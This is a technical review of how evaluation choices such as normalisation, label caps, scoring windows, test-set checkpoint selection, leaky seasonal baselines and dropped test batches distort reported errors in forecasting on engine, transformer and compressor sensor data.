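In a drifting series, the training period and the whole record can have quite different means. Suppose a compressor warms steadily from 60 °C to 80 °C over a year, and the developer trains on the first 80% of the readings. The mean is 68 °C for the training period, 70 °C for the full year and 78 °C for the test period. At long horizons, many models' forecasts drift back towards the average, which is zero after normalisation. A model that forecasts zero throughout the test period will miss by 10 °C on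 average if the developer normalised with the training mean, but by 8 °C with the full-year mean, so leaking the test data into the mean cuts the error by a fifth.

How much a model benefits depends on its design. Ordinary linear regression with an intercept gives identical forecasts under either normalisation because its fitted coefficients adjust. Models that pull their coefficients or forecasts towards zero do not adjust fully. Scaling by the minimum and maximum of the whole record also keeps every test value at or below 1. In live use, a compressor that gets hotter than ever before will produce inputs above 1, and the test will not have shown how the network handles them.

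Roth warns against applying the null result to temporal data without further checks. Roth also compared random with chronological testing on 14 datasets with real timestamps, keeping the training sets the same size. Random testing raised the AUROC by 0.023 on average, but gave a higher score on only eight of the 14. The increase was 0.03 for an electricity market. For credit card fraud it was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 records, but only 0.013 on the full set of 284,000. These figures measure only the effect of the split; Roth did not test how normalisation affects results on drifting sensor data. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from the training data alone takes no extra effort, so developers have no reason to accept the risk.

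## Turbofan engine life: window, sampling and label choices that change the score

Even with training and test data properly separated, a score depends on how the developer defines the right answer, which moments the test covers and how densely the inputs sample the sensors. These choices matter especially in forecasts of an aircraft engine's remaining useful life (RUL), the number of operating cycles left before it fails. Engines rarely fail in service and manufacturers seldom share their records, so most researchers work with simulated engines.

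The most common dataset is C-MAPSS, named after the NASA simulator that generated it. According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), each row is a snapshot of one operating cycle, and every engine starts out healthy and later develops a fault. The training records run until failure, while the test records stop some time before it, and the task is to predict how many cycles remain after the last one recorded. Of the four subsets, FD001 has 100 training and 100 test engines under a single operating condition, and FD002 and FD004 have about 250 of each under six conditions. NASA assigned each engine entirely to either the training or the test set, so near-copies like those in the Cincinnati bearing test cannot end up in both.

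A newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, simulates complete flights using flight conditions recorded aboard a commercial jet. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes its 128 simulated engines, which are divided into eight groups, DS01 to DS08. Each cycle is one flight. An engine wears slowly until a fault sets in, then faster, and reaches the end of its life within about 100 flights, whereas real engines last for thousands.

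### The cap on remaining life

Most researchers do not train their models on the actual remaining life. They limit it to a maximum C, usually 125 cycles in C-MAPSS:

y(t) = min(C, T − t)

where t is the current cycle and T the cycle at which the engine fails. Take an engine that fails at cycle 200. At cycle 50 it has 150 cycles left, but its label is 125. The label stays at 125 up to cycle 75 and then falls by one per cycle to zero. For 75 of the engine's 200 cycles, the right answer is therefore the same number. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, report that between 39% and 49% of the C-MAPSS training rows are at the cap.

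Like smoothing, capping makes the target itself easier to predict. For the 200-cycle engine, always predicting the average gives an RMSE of 57.7 cycles on the actual lives and 41.8 on the capped ones.

The cap's effect on a published score depends on whether the researchers also cap the test labels. Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, capped the predictions at 125 cycles but scored them against the engines' actual remaining lives. More than a fifth of the test engines had over 125 cycles left (57 of 259 in FD002 and 67 of 248 in FD004), and the model could only underestimate these. Raising the cap to 150 reduced the RMSE from 28.2 to 26.1 on FD002 and from 29.1 to 26.3 on FD004. If researchers cap the test labels too, a higher cap usually raises the RMSE, because it makes the target more variable.

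This probably explains much of the disagreement between two recent papers. Adeel's XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, had RMSEs of 28 to 29 cycles on FD002, while Hakyemez and Gökhan report 12.8 for XGBoost on the same 259 engines. Hakyemez and Gökhan seem to have capped the test labels, because their R² of 0.911 implies labels with a standard deviation of about 43 cycles, whereas a constant prediction misses the actual lives by 54 cycles in Adeel's audit. The two papers also used different inputs and settings, so the cap may not explain the whole gap.

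The cap also distorts the score that NASA designed for this task. The penalty is exp(d/10) − 1 for a prediction that is d cycles too long and exp(d/13) − 1 for one that is d cycles too short. Overestimating by 20 cycles adds 6.4 points and underestimating by 20 adds 3.7, because a late warning is more dangerous than an early one. But if an engine has 175 cycles left and the prediction cannot exceed 125, the penalty is at least 45.8. In one of Adeel's FD002 results, 95% of the total penalty came from underestimates, many of them probably forced by the cap.

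*Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation* (Gupta, 2026) varied the cap, window length, normalisation and network over 1,080 training runs, all scored against the actual remaining lives. On FD002, the choice of cap (100, 125 or 150) accounted for 56% of the variation in average RMSE between settings. Normalisation accounted for another 27%, which leaves at most 17% for the type of network, the window length and all interactions. A ranking of networks tested with different caps is therefore likely to reflect differences in the caps as well as in the networks.

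### One prediction per engine

On C-MAPSS, researchers usually score only the last window of each test record. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern, with RUL capped at 125 cycles, 30-cycle windows and one prediction per engine. Its LSTM had an RMSE of 15.5 cycles on FD001 and 13.7 on FD003.

Scoring only the last row of each engine's test record gives every engine equal weight, and the predictions are nearly independent because they come from different engines. But the FD001 score then rests on only 100 of the 13,096 test rows and depends on where NASA cut each record. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts are steady. A maintenance planner would have little use for a forecast that jumps from 40 cycles left after one flight to 70 after the next.

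The alternative is to score every window. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) does this by working backwards from the end of each engine's record. If an engine has 50 cycles left at that point, it had 60 left ten cycles earlier.

Suppose the record of the 200-cycle engine stops at cycle 150. Last-window scoring uses one prediction, for which the correct value is 50. With windows of 30 cycles, scoring every window uses 121 predictions, and the correct value is 125 for 46 of them. A model that only detects that an engine is healthy will do well on those 46. Engines with long records also count for more because they supply more windows.

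Neither method leaks data, but their scores can't be compared directly. *Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data* (2025) uses one prediction per engine for C-MAPSS and many time steps per engine for N-CMAPSS. An RMSE of 13 cycles on one dataset and 3 on the other is therefore weak evidence of which forecasts are better, even before accounting for the shorter engine lives in N-CMAPSS.

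### Fifteen studies, few shared settings

*CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) compared the settings of 15 earlier N-CMAPSS studies. Some studies used every sensor sample, and others used only one in 1,000. Their windows ranged from 2 to 200 samples. Two studies capped the remaining-life label, one at 65 flights and the other at 120. One used no cap, and one offered a choice of label. Cheng and Miao found no reported cap for the other 11. The cap of 120 could not have had any effect, because no engine in the dataset lasts much beyond 100 flights.

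Window lengths are hard to compare when studies sample the data at different rates. The DS02 group has about 10,000 samples per flight. One of the surveyed studies used windows of 60 samples at the full rate, which is less than 1% of an average flight. Another kept only one sample in 1,000 and used windows of 70 samples, so each window covered about seven flights.

Cheng and Miao then proposed a fixed set of rules. They kept only the cruise part of each flight, cut it into windows of 256 samples at the full sampling rate with a stride of 10, and scored every test window against capped labels. They tested four networks on nine datasets. Two of the networks were an LSTM and a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The other two were a TCN, which applies learned filters along the time axis, and TSMixer, which alternately combines values across time and across sensors.

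The cruise was taken to be the longest level stretch in the whole flight, after smoothing the altitude with a centred median. This can only be done after landing. It is not leakage here, because the forecast is measured in flights and can be made once the aircraft is on the ground. However, 420 of the 7,473 flights had no level stretch long enough, so they get no forecast under these rules.

### Tightening the cap

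Cheng and Miao based each dataset's cap on its shortest period of accelerated wear. The highest cap equals that period. With the two lower caps, the countdown starts only when the simulated damage would have reached 5% or 10% of its final level. For DS04, this gives caps of 52, 43 and 38 flights.

The table shows how the RMSE, in flights, changes with the cap. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the error of always predicting the average label for engines that last 85.6 flights, the average life in DS04.

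| Damage at start of countdown | TSMixer, mean of nine datasets | TSMixer, DS04 | LSTM, DS04 | Constant prediction, DS04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.56 | 6.90 | 17.33 | 17.3 |
| 5% | 3.46 | 4.72 | 13.97 | 13.9 |
| 10% | 2.98 | 4.25 | 11.92 | 11.9 |

The mean RMSE of TSMixer fell by 35% from the loosest cap to the tightest, but such a fall does not necessarily mean that the forecasts became more accurate. On DS04, the RMSE of the LSTM fell by 31% even though the model did about as well as a constant prediction at every cap, and so had apparently learned nothing about the condition of these engines. The GRU had nearly the same errors as the LSTM on this dataset.

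TSMixer beat the constant prediction on DS04 under all three caps, with skill scores of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.64. Most of the improvement in its RMSE therefore came from the easier labels, and the tightest cap did not give the highest skill. Cheng and Miao rightly advise against combining results from different caps in one ranking. Reporting the error of a constant prediction beside each score would also show readers how much the labels contribute to it.

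### Thinning the samples or lengthening the stride

A flight produces far more data than most researchers want to process. They can reduce it by a factor of ten either by keeping only every tenth sample before cutting windows, or by keeping all the samples and starting a new window at every tenth one. The two methods give the network different inputs.

Cheng and Miao work through a cruise of 2,560 samples and windows of 256:

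- With a stride of 10 at the full rate, there are (2,560 − 256)/10 + 1 windows, or 231 after rounding down. Each covers 256 consecutive time steps.
- After thinning by ten, only 256 samples remain, which is exactly one window. It spans almost the whole cruise.

The long window shows slow changes during the flight, while the short ones keep rapid fluctuations that thinning the data would remove. The better choice depends on how wear shows up in the sensor readings.

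Thinning can also remove flights from the test. A cruise of 2,000 samples yields 175 windows with a stride of 10, but thinning it to 200 samples leaves too few to fill even one window. A developer who thins the data without shortening the window may therefore drop the shorter flights without noticing.

For a fairer comparison, Cheng and Miao adjusted the strides so that both methods gave about the same number of windows. TSMixer then had a mean RMSE of 3.69 with strides and 3.85 with thinning. Cheng and Miao take this as support for strides, but the evidence is weak. Thinning did better on four of the nine datasets, and without DS04 the means would be 3.15 and 3.14. On DS04, repeated runs of the same method varied by more than the difference between the methods.

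### Cruise or the whole flight

On the cruise data, TSMixer had a lower mean RMSE than TCN, 3.46 against 3.89, and did better on eight of the nine datasets. When Cheng and Miao used whole flights, TCN did slightly better, at 2.95 against 3.00.

That reversal is too small to show which network is better on whole flights, because TSMixer's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.95 on DS04. It is safer to conclude that its lead on cruise data did not extend to whole flights.

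Both networks had lower errors on whole flights than on cruise alone. Whole flights supplied about four times as many training windows and a different set of test windows, which could explain some or all of the difference, but climb and descent may well also contain signs of wear that cruise does not. Restricting the data to cruise makes networks easier to compare under steady conditions, as Cheng and Miao intended. However, an airline has data from the whole flight and no reason to discard nearly three-quarters of the samples unless that improves the forecast.

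### Choosing a checkpoint on the test data

Capping the labels, scoring one window per engine, thinning the samples and using only the cruise phase all change the task, but they don't leak data. Two other practices in this literature depend on information that an operator would not have.

N-CMAPSS includes ten "health parameters", the settings used to simulate damage. Arias Chao and colleagues supply them for research that combines physics with machine learning, and describe them as unobservable. According to Cheng and Miao's survey, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues used health parameters as inputs for DS02 after removing seven that were constant. The remaining three would be those the simulator degrades in DS02: the efficiency of one turbine, and the efficiency and flow of another. If Wu and colleagues took these values directly from the data files, their model had the simulated damage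 as an input.

The other practice is choosing a *checkpoint*, a version of the network saved during training, by its error on the test set. Cheng and Miao trained each network for 50 passes through the training data, recorded its lowest test RMSE, and averaged these minima over five runs. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest test error requires knowing when the test engines failed, which nobody knows about an engine still in service. This is leakage, even though no test readings entered the training data.

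To see why it biases the score, write the measured error after pass k as

m(k) = e(k) + n(k)

where e(k) is the error the checkpoint would have over many new engines and n(k) is the luck of this particular test set, which averages zero. Choosing the smallest m(k) favours passes with a negative n(k). The expected minimum of the measured errors can therefore be no higher than the smallest true error, and is usually lower. If 50 checkpoints were equally good and their luck was independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 flights, the lowest measured error would be about 0.45 too low on average. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the real bias is usually smaller.

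Guan (2018) points out in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* that the same bias affects validation data. The 614,293 test windows in CruiseBench offer little protection against it, since those in DS02, for example, come from only three engines.

*A deep adversarial approach based on multi-sensor fusion for remaining useful life* (2019) reports an average RMSE of 16.91 cycles over 50 training iterations on FD001, and a minimum of 14.69. Reporting only the best iteration instead of the average would therefore lower the error by 2.2 cycles. Not all of this gap is bias, since some iterations may have produced better models, but a developer without the test labels could not have known which iteration to keep.

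Cheng and Miao do not measure the bias in their results. They say their learning curves reach the minima through stable training rather than in isolated dips, which suggests that the bias is modest. TSMixer's lead of 0.43 on cruise data may well remain without it. Differences of 0.05 or 0.16 are harder to trust, because taking the minimum test error also favours whichever network's error fluctuates more.

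A validation set would remove this bias. DS02 has six training engines, so a developer could hold out each in turn, note the number of passes that gives the lowest error on it, and average the six numbers. The developer would then train on all six engines for that many passes and score the test engines once. The score would probably be somewhat worse, but it would come from a procedure an airline could follow.

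Gupta similarly used 20% of the C-MAPSS training engines to choose the number of training passes, then retrained on all of them. In a follow-up on FD002 and FD004, returning the validation engines to the training set lowered the RMSE by 0.2 to 1.1 cycles on average. Validation therefore doesn't have to reduce the data used to train the final model. *A stacked deep convolutional neural network to predict the remaining useful life* (2021) estimated its score in a 2021 competition by cross-validation, and the organisers' result on 38 hidden engines was very close to that estimate.

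Researchers can also overuse a test set collectively. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) counted more than 70 publications that used the C-MAPSS data. The true lives of the test engines in FD001 to FD004 are public, so anyone can try many models on them and publish the best. Adeel had already scored earlier models on the same engines and therefore calls the new results retrospective.

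The organisers of a 2008 competition with similar data took more care. They kept the true lives secret and allowed one submission a day on the first test set but only one in total on the final set. The top-ranked entry on the first set had an RMSE of 12.4 cycles, and the winner on the final set had 23.4. Overfitting may explain part of this difference, but the organisers had also changed the distribution of remaining lives, partly to catch methods that capped their predictions to avoid the penalty for late warnings.

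### When a cap makes sense

Capping the training labels is well justified. *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) gives the usual two reasons: a healthy engine shows almost no sign of wear, and accuracy matters most for maintenance when little life remains. An error of 20 cycles is serious when an engine has 15 cycles left but makes little difference when it has 180.

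The argument for capping the remaining-life label is even stronger in C-MAPSS. Arias Chao and colleagues explain that when a fault begins does not depend on how the engine has operated, so no model can predict it from earlier readings. Without a cap, a network would have to learn to predict exact remaining life from data that lack the necessary information.

The argument is weaker for N-CMAPSS, where a fault begins once a component has absorbed a certain amount of energy. In DS02, the fault began after 19 flights in an engine used for long flights and after 36 in one used for short flights. A model could use this pattern to estimate life before the fault appears. The caps in Cheng and Miao are no longer than the shortest period of accelerated wear, so estimating life this early would not improve a model's score.

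A developer can cap the training labels and still report test error against the engines' actual remaining lives, separately for engines above and below the cap. The right cap also depends on how much notice the operator needs. If a replacement part takes 60 flights to arrive, a model trained with labels capped at 38 flights cannot distinguish an engine that needs the part ordered today from one that can wait.

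## Electricity transformer temperature: long horizons and a baseline that reads the future

Studies of engine life are hard to compare because almost every team chooses its own settings. Researchers who forecast hundreds of steps ahead mostly use the same few public datasets and four horizons. This makes their scores easier to compare, but a mistake in widely copied code can affect many papers at once.

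The best-known of these datasets is ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature). *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced it together with the neural network of that name. The dataset covers two power transformers in two Chinese counties from July 2016 to July 2018. Each row contains the transformer's oil temperature and six measures of electrical load. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly values, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 contain 15-minute values for the same transformers. According to the description on OpenML, a data-sharing site, the donors wanted to predict whether the oil would stay at a safe temperature and to investigate how much load a transformer could carry.

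### The customary horizons in clock time

Papers usually report errors for horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Each horizon covers four times as much clock time at the slower sampling rate as at the faster one.

| Steps | Hourly data | 15-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 days | 1 day |
| 192 | 8 days | 2 days |
| 336 | 14 days | 3.5 days |
| 720 | 30 days | 7.5 days |

A one-day forecast could help an operator decide how much load a transformer may carry tomorrow. Forecasts for two to eight days could help choose a day to take a neighbouring transformer out of service, since this one would have to carry its load. At 14 or 30 days, the temperature in a given hour depends on weather that nobody can predict that far ahead, but a forecast can still give the likely average level and daily cycle, which may be enough to plan a long outage. An operator who expects an overload this evening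 needs a forecast a few hours ahead, which none of the four horizons isolates.

The published scores are also averages over every step up to the horizon. On the hourly data, the 720-step score averages errors from one hour to 30 days ahead. It usually also averages over all seven columns, after dividing each by its standard deviation in the training data, so oil temperature gets only a seventh of the weight. A mean squared error (MSE) of 0.37 therefore means a typical error of about 0.61 standard deviations across temperature and loads together, which an operator cannot convert into degrees.

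The usual split, described in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), uses 12 months for training, four for validation and four for testing, and leaves the rest of the record unused. The hourly test period has 2,880 steps and runs from about late October 2017 to late February 2018. It contains no summer, when hot weather makes overheating more likely. At a horizon of 720 steps, there are 2,161 test windows, but only four fit without overlapping.

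### A baseline that copies future values

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, used the seasonal naive forecast (the last observed cycle, repeated) as a baseline for retrieval methods, which look up patterns in the training record that lie outside a model's lookback window. They warn that a common shorthand for this baseline leaks the answer:

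ŷ(t+h) = y(t+h−L)

Here L is the cycle length in steps, and the formula copies the value one cycle before each target. When h ≤ L, that value is already known at the origin t. When h > L, it lies h − L steps after the origin. With hourly data, a daily cycle (L = 24) and a horizon of 336 steps, 312 of the 336 forecasts (93%) copy future readings.

The correct version keeps returning to the last cycle before the origin:

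ŷ(t+h) = y(t − L + 1 + ((h − 1) mod L))

"mod L" gives the remainder after dividing by L, so the index returns to the start of the cycle every L steps. Suppose a cycle has four steps, the last observed cycle was 50, 54, 60 and 52 °C, and the transformer is warming by 2 °C per cycle.

| Step ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual temperature | 52 | 56 | 62 | 54 | 54 | 58 | 64 | 56 |
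| Correct forecast | 50 | 54 | 60 | 52 | 50 | 54 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaky forecast | 50 | 54 | 60 | 52 | 52 | 56 | 62 | 54 |

The two versions give the same forecast for the first cycle. In the second, the correct forecast misses by 4 °C, while the leaky one still misses by 2 °C because it has copied the first four actual values. Over 14 cycles of steady warming, the correct version's mean squared error would be 72.5 times that of the leaky one. The leak helps when the level drifts, but it would not help if the series repeated exactly or repeated with independent noise around a fixed pattern.

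On ETTh2, which drifts and has only a weak daily cycle, the leaky baseline's error appeared to be 15% lower than that of six trained neural networks given only the last 12 hours of data. The correct version's error was 6% higher than theirs. The leak therefore removed about a fifth of the baseline's squared error, enough to reverse the conclusion. The 6% matches the average of the results at 96 and 336 steps; over all four horizons, the correct version's error was 4.6% higher.

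Whether the shorthand reads past the origin depends on the sampling interval and the horizon. In the 15-minute data, a day has 96 steps, so the shorthand never reads past the origin at a horizon of 96, but it does for 87% of its forecasts at a horizon of 720. With hourly data, the share is already 75% at the shortest horizon. A developer who checks the code only on ETTm1 at 96 steps will therefore miss the error.

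Cakiroglu and colleagues noticed the error when they used the validation data to choose the best lag for each column. For every smooth column, the best lag was two steps. Repeating the last two readings for a fortnight would be an absurd forecast, but with a lag of two the leaky formula instead copies the reading from two steps before each target. A more direct check is to give the function only the data up to the forecast origin, because the leaky version will then need readings that do not exist.

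The leaky score would be valid for an easier task, forecasting 24 hours ahead with an update every hour, because each copied value is available one day before its target. The same formula leaks future data when its score is reported for a two-week forecast made at a single origin.

A leak in a baseline usually makes the researchers' own model look worse than it is, and may lead them to abandon a good method. In this case it would have strengthened the paper's main argument, that simple copying can beat trained networks. The corrected figures look reliable because Ait Yahia and colleagues got almost the same results when they calculated the baseline with their own code. At 96 steps, their MSE was 0.512 on ETTh1 and 0.391 on ETTh2, compared with 0.513 and 0.391 in the study by Cakiroglu and colleagues.

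### How the lookback window changes the comparison

Even the correct baseline can seem impressive if the networks it is compared with get too little input data. Cakiroglu and colleagues retrained the six networks with lookback windows of 12 to 96 steps and compared each with the repeated cycle. The table shows the difference in MSE, averaged over horizons of 96 and 336 steps. A negative value means the repeated cycle did better.

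| Dataset | Steps per day | 12-step lookback | 24 | 48 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 24 | −9% | +18% | +29% | +33% |
| ETTm1 | 96 | −47% | −31% | −6% | +25% |

On both datasets, the advantage disappeared by the time the window covered a full day. On ETTh2 and ETTm2, the repeated cycle did worse than the networks at every lookback, as expected given the weak daily cycles in those datasets.

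The baseline always uses a whole day of readings, so its error is the same at every lookback. For ETTm1 at a 96-step horizon, its MSE is 0.427. The networks averaged 0.834 with 12 readings (three hours), an eighth of what the baseline used, and 0.332 with a whole day. Retuning two of the networks at the 12-step lookback lowered their errors by 3% to 32% on ETTm1 and two other datasets, but the baseline's repeated cycle still beat them by 12% to 54%. Cakiroglu and colleagues call the 12-step window a stress test and do not recommend it for use.

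They also tested a small retrieval method of their own in 1,656 runs on artificial data, varying the cycle length, horizon and lookback separately. The lookback at which retrieval stopped helping correlated at 0.71 with the cycle length and −0.23 with the horizon. A longer cycle therefore often requires a longer lookback, but a longer forecast alone does not.

### Choosing a lookback for each model

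Most comparisons have used a lookback of 96 steps for every model. That covers a day of 15-minute readings or four days of hourly ones, but not the weekly cycle in hourly electricity use, which takes 168 steps. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) argues that each model should have its own best lookback, since a forecaster normally has the whole history available. Its example is a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, which a linear model can predict perfectly from a lookback of 100 by copying the previous period. The conclusion is right, but the example is poor because a linear model can continue a noiseless sine wave exactly from any two successive values. A repeating pattern with a less regular shape would be a better example.

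Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) support it better with measurements in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They tuned DLinear, a simple linear model, on weather readings taken every ten minutes. With the settings that all models shared, including a lookback of 96 steps (16 hours), its MSE at the shortest horizon was 0.198. Tuning the lookback and other settings lowered it by 15%, to 0.168. DLinear's developers had already warned that inputs shorter than 336 steps were too short for it, so the shared lookback put a baseline at a known disadvantage.

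The longest lookback window is not always the best. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the published results of CycleNet-Linear, a linear model that also learns the shape of a recurring cycle. On ETTh1, its MSE was 0.433 with a lookback of 96 steps, 0.416 with 336 and 0.430 with 720. That spread of 0.017 is larger than the gaps between some competing models. Three small models, all tested with a lookback of 720, scored 0.403, 0.404 and 0.406 on the same dataset. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) likewise found that the best lookback depends on the data and the model.

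The developer should use the validation data to choose the lookback separately for each model. All models should forecast from the same origins, so a longer window must take its extra readings from before the test period rather than shorten the test. The models should also get similar amounts of tuning. If a new model gets 40 trials and the baseline runs with its default settings, part of the difference in accuracy comes from the tuning.

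A fixed lookback is still appropriate when no more history is available. A newly installed sensor may have only a day of readings, or a small device may not have room to store more. A fixed lookback also lets researchers test which model makes better use of the same 96 values. But an operator with two years of records needs to know how accurate each model is with all the history it can use.

### Discarded test batches

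Programs usually calculate test forecasts in batches. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete, and a setting called "drop last" discards it. As *XCTFormer* (2026) explains, many older studies used this setting because they averaged the errors batch by batch, which would otherwise give the windows in a small final batch too much weight. It is better to keep every window and weight each batch's average error by the batch's size.

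*TFB*, a benchmark of forecasting methods (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), showed how much the discarded windows can affect the measured error. The hourly test period of 2,880 steps gives 2,545 windows at a 336-step horizon. The table combines the paper's MSE results for ETTh2 with the number of windows each batch size discards at that horizon.

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | FEDformer | DLinear |
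|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.487 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.483 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.473 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.454 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.374 | 0.425 |

PatchTST's error fell by 17% without any change to its forecasts. The ranking also changed. FEDformer, another neural network, was best when every window was counted, but PatchTST was best at batch sizes of 64 and above.

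The discarded windows are always the latest ones, and on ETTh2 they happened to be hard to forecast. If these results are for the 336-step horizon, they imply that the MSE on the last 113 windows was about 1.4 for PatchTST, more than three times its average, and about 0.84 for FEDformer. Leaving those windows out therefore improved PatchTST's score more than FEDformer's. The targets in those windows run to late February 2018, so the Chinese New Year holiday may have disturbed the usual load pattern.

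The error score is too low in this case because the test has silently become easier, not because future data reach the model. The effect is largest on short datasets, where one batch is a large share of the test set. A batch size of 512 discards 20% of the hourly windows at this horizon, but only 4% of the 15-minute ones. *SparseTSF* (2024) traces the fault to the code released with Informer and reports that it markedly improved scores on ETTh1 and ETTh2 when batches were large, with little effect elsewhere.

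Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 models in September 2026 and found that six still discarded test windows by default, although only one of the six predates the discovery of this fault. Another, xPatch, keeps the setting to match older published results, but this is disclosed and readers are directed to scores obtained without it. A seventh model uses the same setting but discards no windows, because each of its test batches contains only one.

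### No consistent winner

Because so many choices affect the scores, a new model can easily appear to be the best. Brigato and colleagues retested five leading models whose developers had reported winning many or most of their comparisons. They tuned each model on 14 datasets, with lookbacks between 96 and 512 steps, and trained more than 3,500 networks. Ranked by mean MSE, the models had average ranks from 2.93 to 3.21; if they were equally good, each would average 3.

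They then took six datasets, including the four from ETT, and left out one horizon at a time. The table gives the average MSE of four models and omits the fifth, TimeMixer, which failed to train properly on one dataset.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
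| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models come first, depending on which horizon is omitted. DLinear wins when 336 is left out, but an unusual result on one of the six datasets may explain this. The averages imply that its MSE was 0.68 at 336 steps but only 0.47 at 720, although the longer horizon should be harder. That possibility is itself a good reason to distrust a ranking based on simple averages.

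Brigato and colleagues also built a sixth model, iPatch, which had the best average rank. But a Friedman test, which compares average ranks across datasets, gave a p-value of 0.95, so differences at least this large would be very common among equally good models. They still claim that iPatch beats iTransformer, because it did better on 11 of the 14 datasets. An exact two-sided test of 11 wins in 14 gives p = 0.057, and they compared 15 pairs of models, so one such result could easily arise by chance.

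The ETT data can also distort rankings because its four datasets describe only two transformers, so a model that suits those two machines can win on all four. The best model can also depend on the sampling rate. For the second transformer, DLinear had the highest error of the five models on the hourly data and the lowest on the 15-minute data. The choice of model may therefore still matter for a particular utility, even without an overall winner, and the utility can compare models on its own records.

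A later version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks, and reached the same conclusion. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a 2026 position paper, attributes much of the inconsistency to design differences that researchers treat as minor implementation details.

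### The case for standard horizons

These problems do not justify abandoning the four horizons. Before the horizons became customary, deep-learning studies typically chose their own four to six test datasets and followed no common procedure, according to *It's TIME* (2026). In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) criticise the field's focus on small reductions in average error but accept that standardisation made results easier to compare.

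A fixed set of horizons also limits how far researchers can select favourable results. The experiment with omitted horizons shows that dropping just one could often change the winner. Shared settings also help to expose mistakes. Two teams could confirm each other's seasonal naive scores to within 0.001 only because they used the same data, split and horizon.

Researchers can keep that advantage and still make the results more useful. They can report the seasonal naive forecast, which papers almost never do, according to Ait Yahia and colleagues. In their tests on ETT, simple linear models had an MSE 21% to 38% lower than this baseline, so forecasts at the customary horizons can have real skill. Researchers can also report the oil temperature separately, in degrees, at the lead times an operator needs. This requires no new model or benchmark, because a 96-step hourly forecast already contains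 the prediction for six hours ahead.

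## Wells, drilling rigs and compressors: choosing a horizon, and testing pretrained models

The same model can look almost perfect or rather poor on the same sensor, depending on how far ahead it forecasts. The effect is easy to measure with an artificial sensor, because anyone can calculate its best possible forecast.

### One sensor at five horizons

Suppose the compressor's temperature varies around 70 °C with a standard deviation s of 2 °C. Each minute it keeps 99% of its deviation from 70 °C and receives a fresh random shock e:

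x(t+1) − 70 = φ[x(t) − 70] + e(t+1), with φ = 0.99

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive series. Readings h minutes apart have a correlation of φʰ. Nobody can predict the shocks, so the best forecast h minutes ahead multiplies the current deviation by φʰ. If the compressor is at 74 °C at 14:00, the best forecast is 73.96 °C for 14:01 and 72.2 °C for 15:00.

These forecasts have a variance of φ²ʰs², and the errors account for the rest of the temperature's variance:

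error variance of the best forecast = s²(1 − φ²ʰ), so R² = φ²ʰ

Persistence misses by the difference between two readings with a correlation of φʰ:

error variance of persistence = 2s²(1 − φʰ)

Since 1 − φ²ʰ = (1 − φʰ)(1 + φʰ), the error variance of the best forecast is (1 + φʰ)/2 times that of persistence. The best forecast therefore reduces the expected squared error by a fraction (1 − φʰ)/2 relative to persistence.

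| Minutes ahead | R² of best forecast | RMSE of best forecast | RMSE of persistence | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.282 °C | 0.283 °C | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.85 °C | 0.87 °C | 4.8% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 1.35 °C | 1.44 °C | 13% |
| 60 | 0.30 | 1.67 °C | 1.90 °C | 23% |
| 240 | 0.01 | 1.99 °C | 2.70 °C | 46% |

At a one-minute horizon, the model has an R² of 0.98, the same as persistence, which repeats the last reading. At 60 minutes, the model's R² is only 0.30, but it forecasts better than persistence.

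The last row shows why persistence should not be the only baseline. Four hours ahead, the best forecast is so close to 70 °C that it gives an operator almost no information. Its squared error is still 46% lower than that of persistence, because an old reading is a worse guess than the long-run mean. A developer should therefore compare a long-horizon forecast with the mean as well. Against the better of these two baselines, the largest reduction any model of this sensor can achieve is 25%, at a horizon of about 69 minutes, where φʰ is 0.5.

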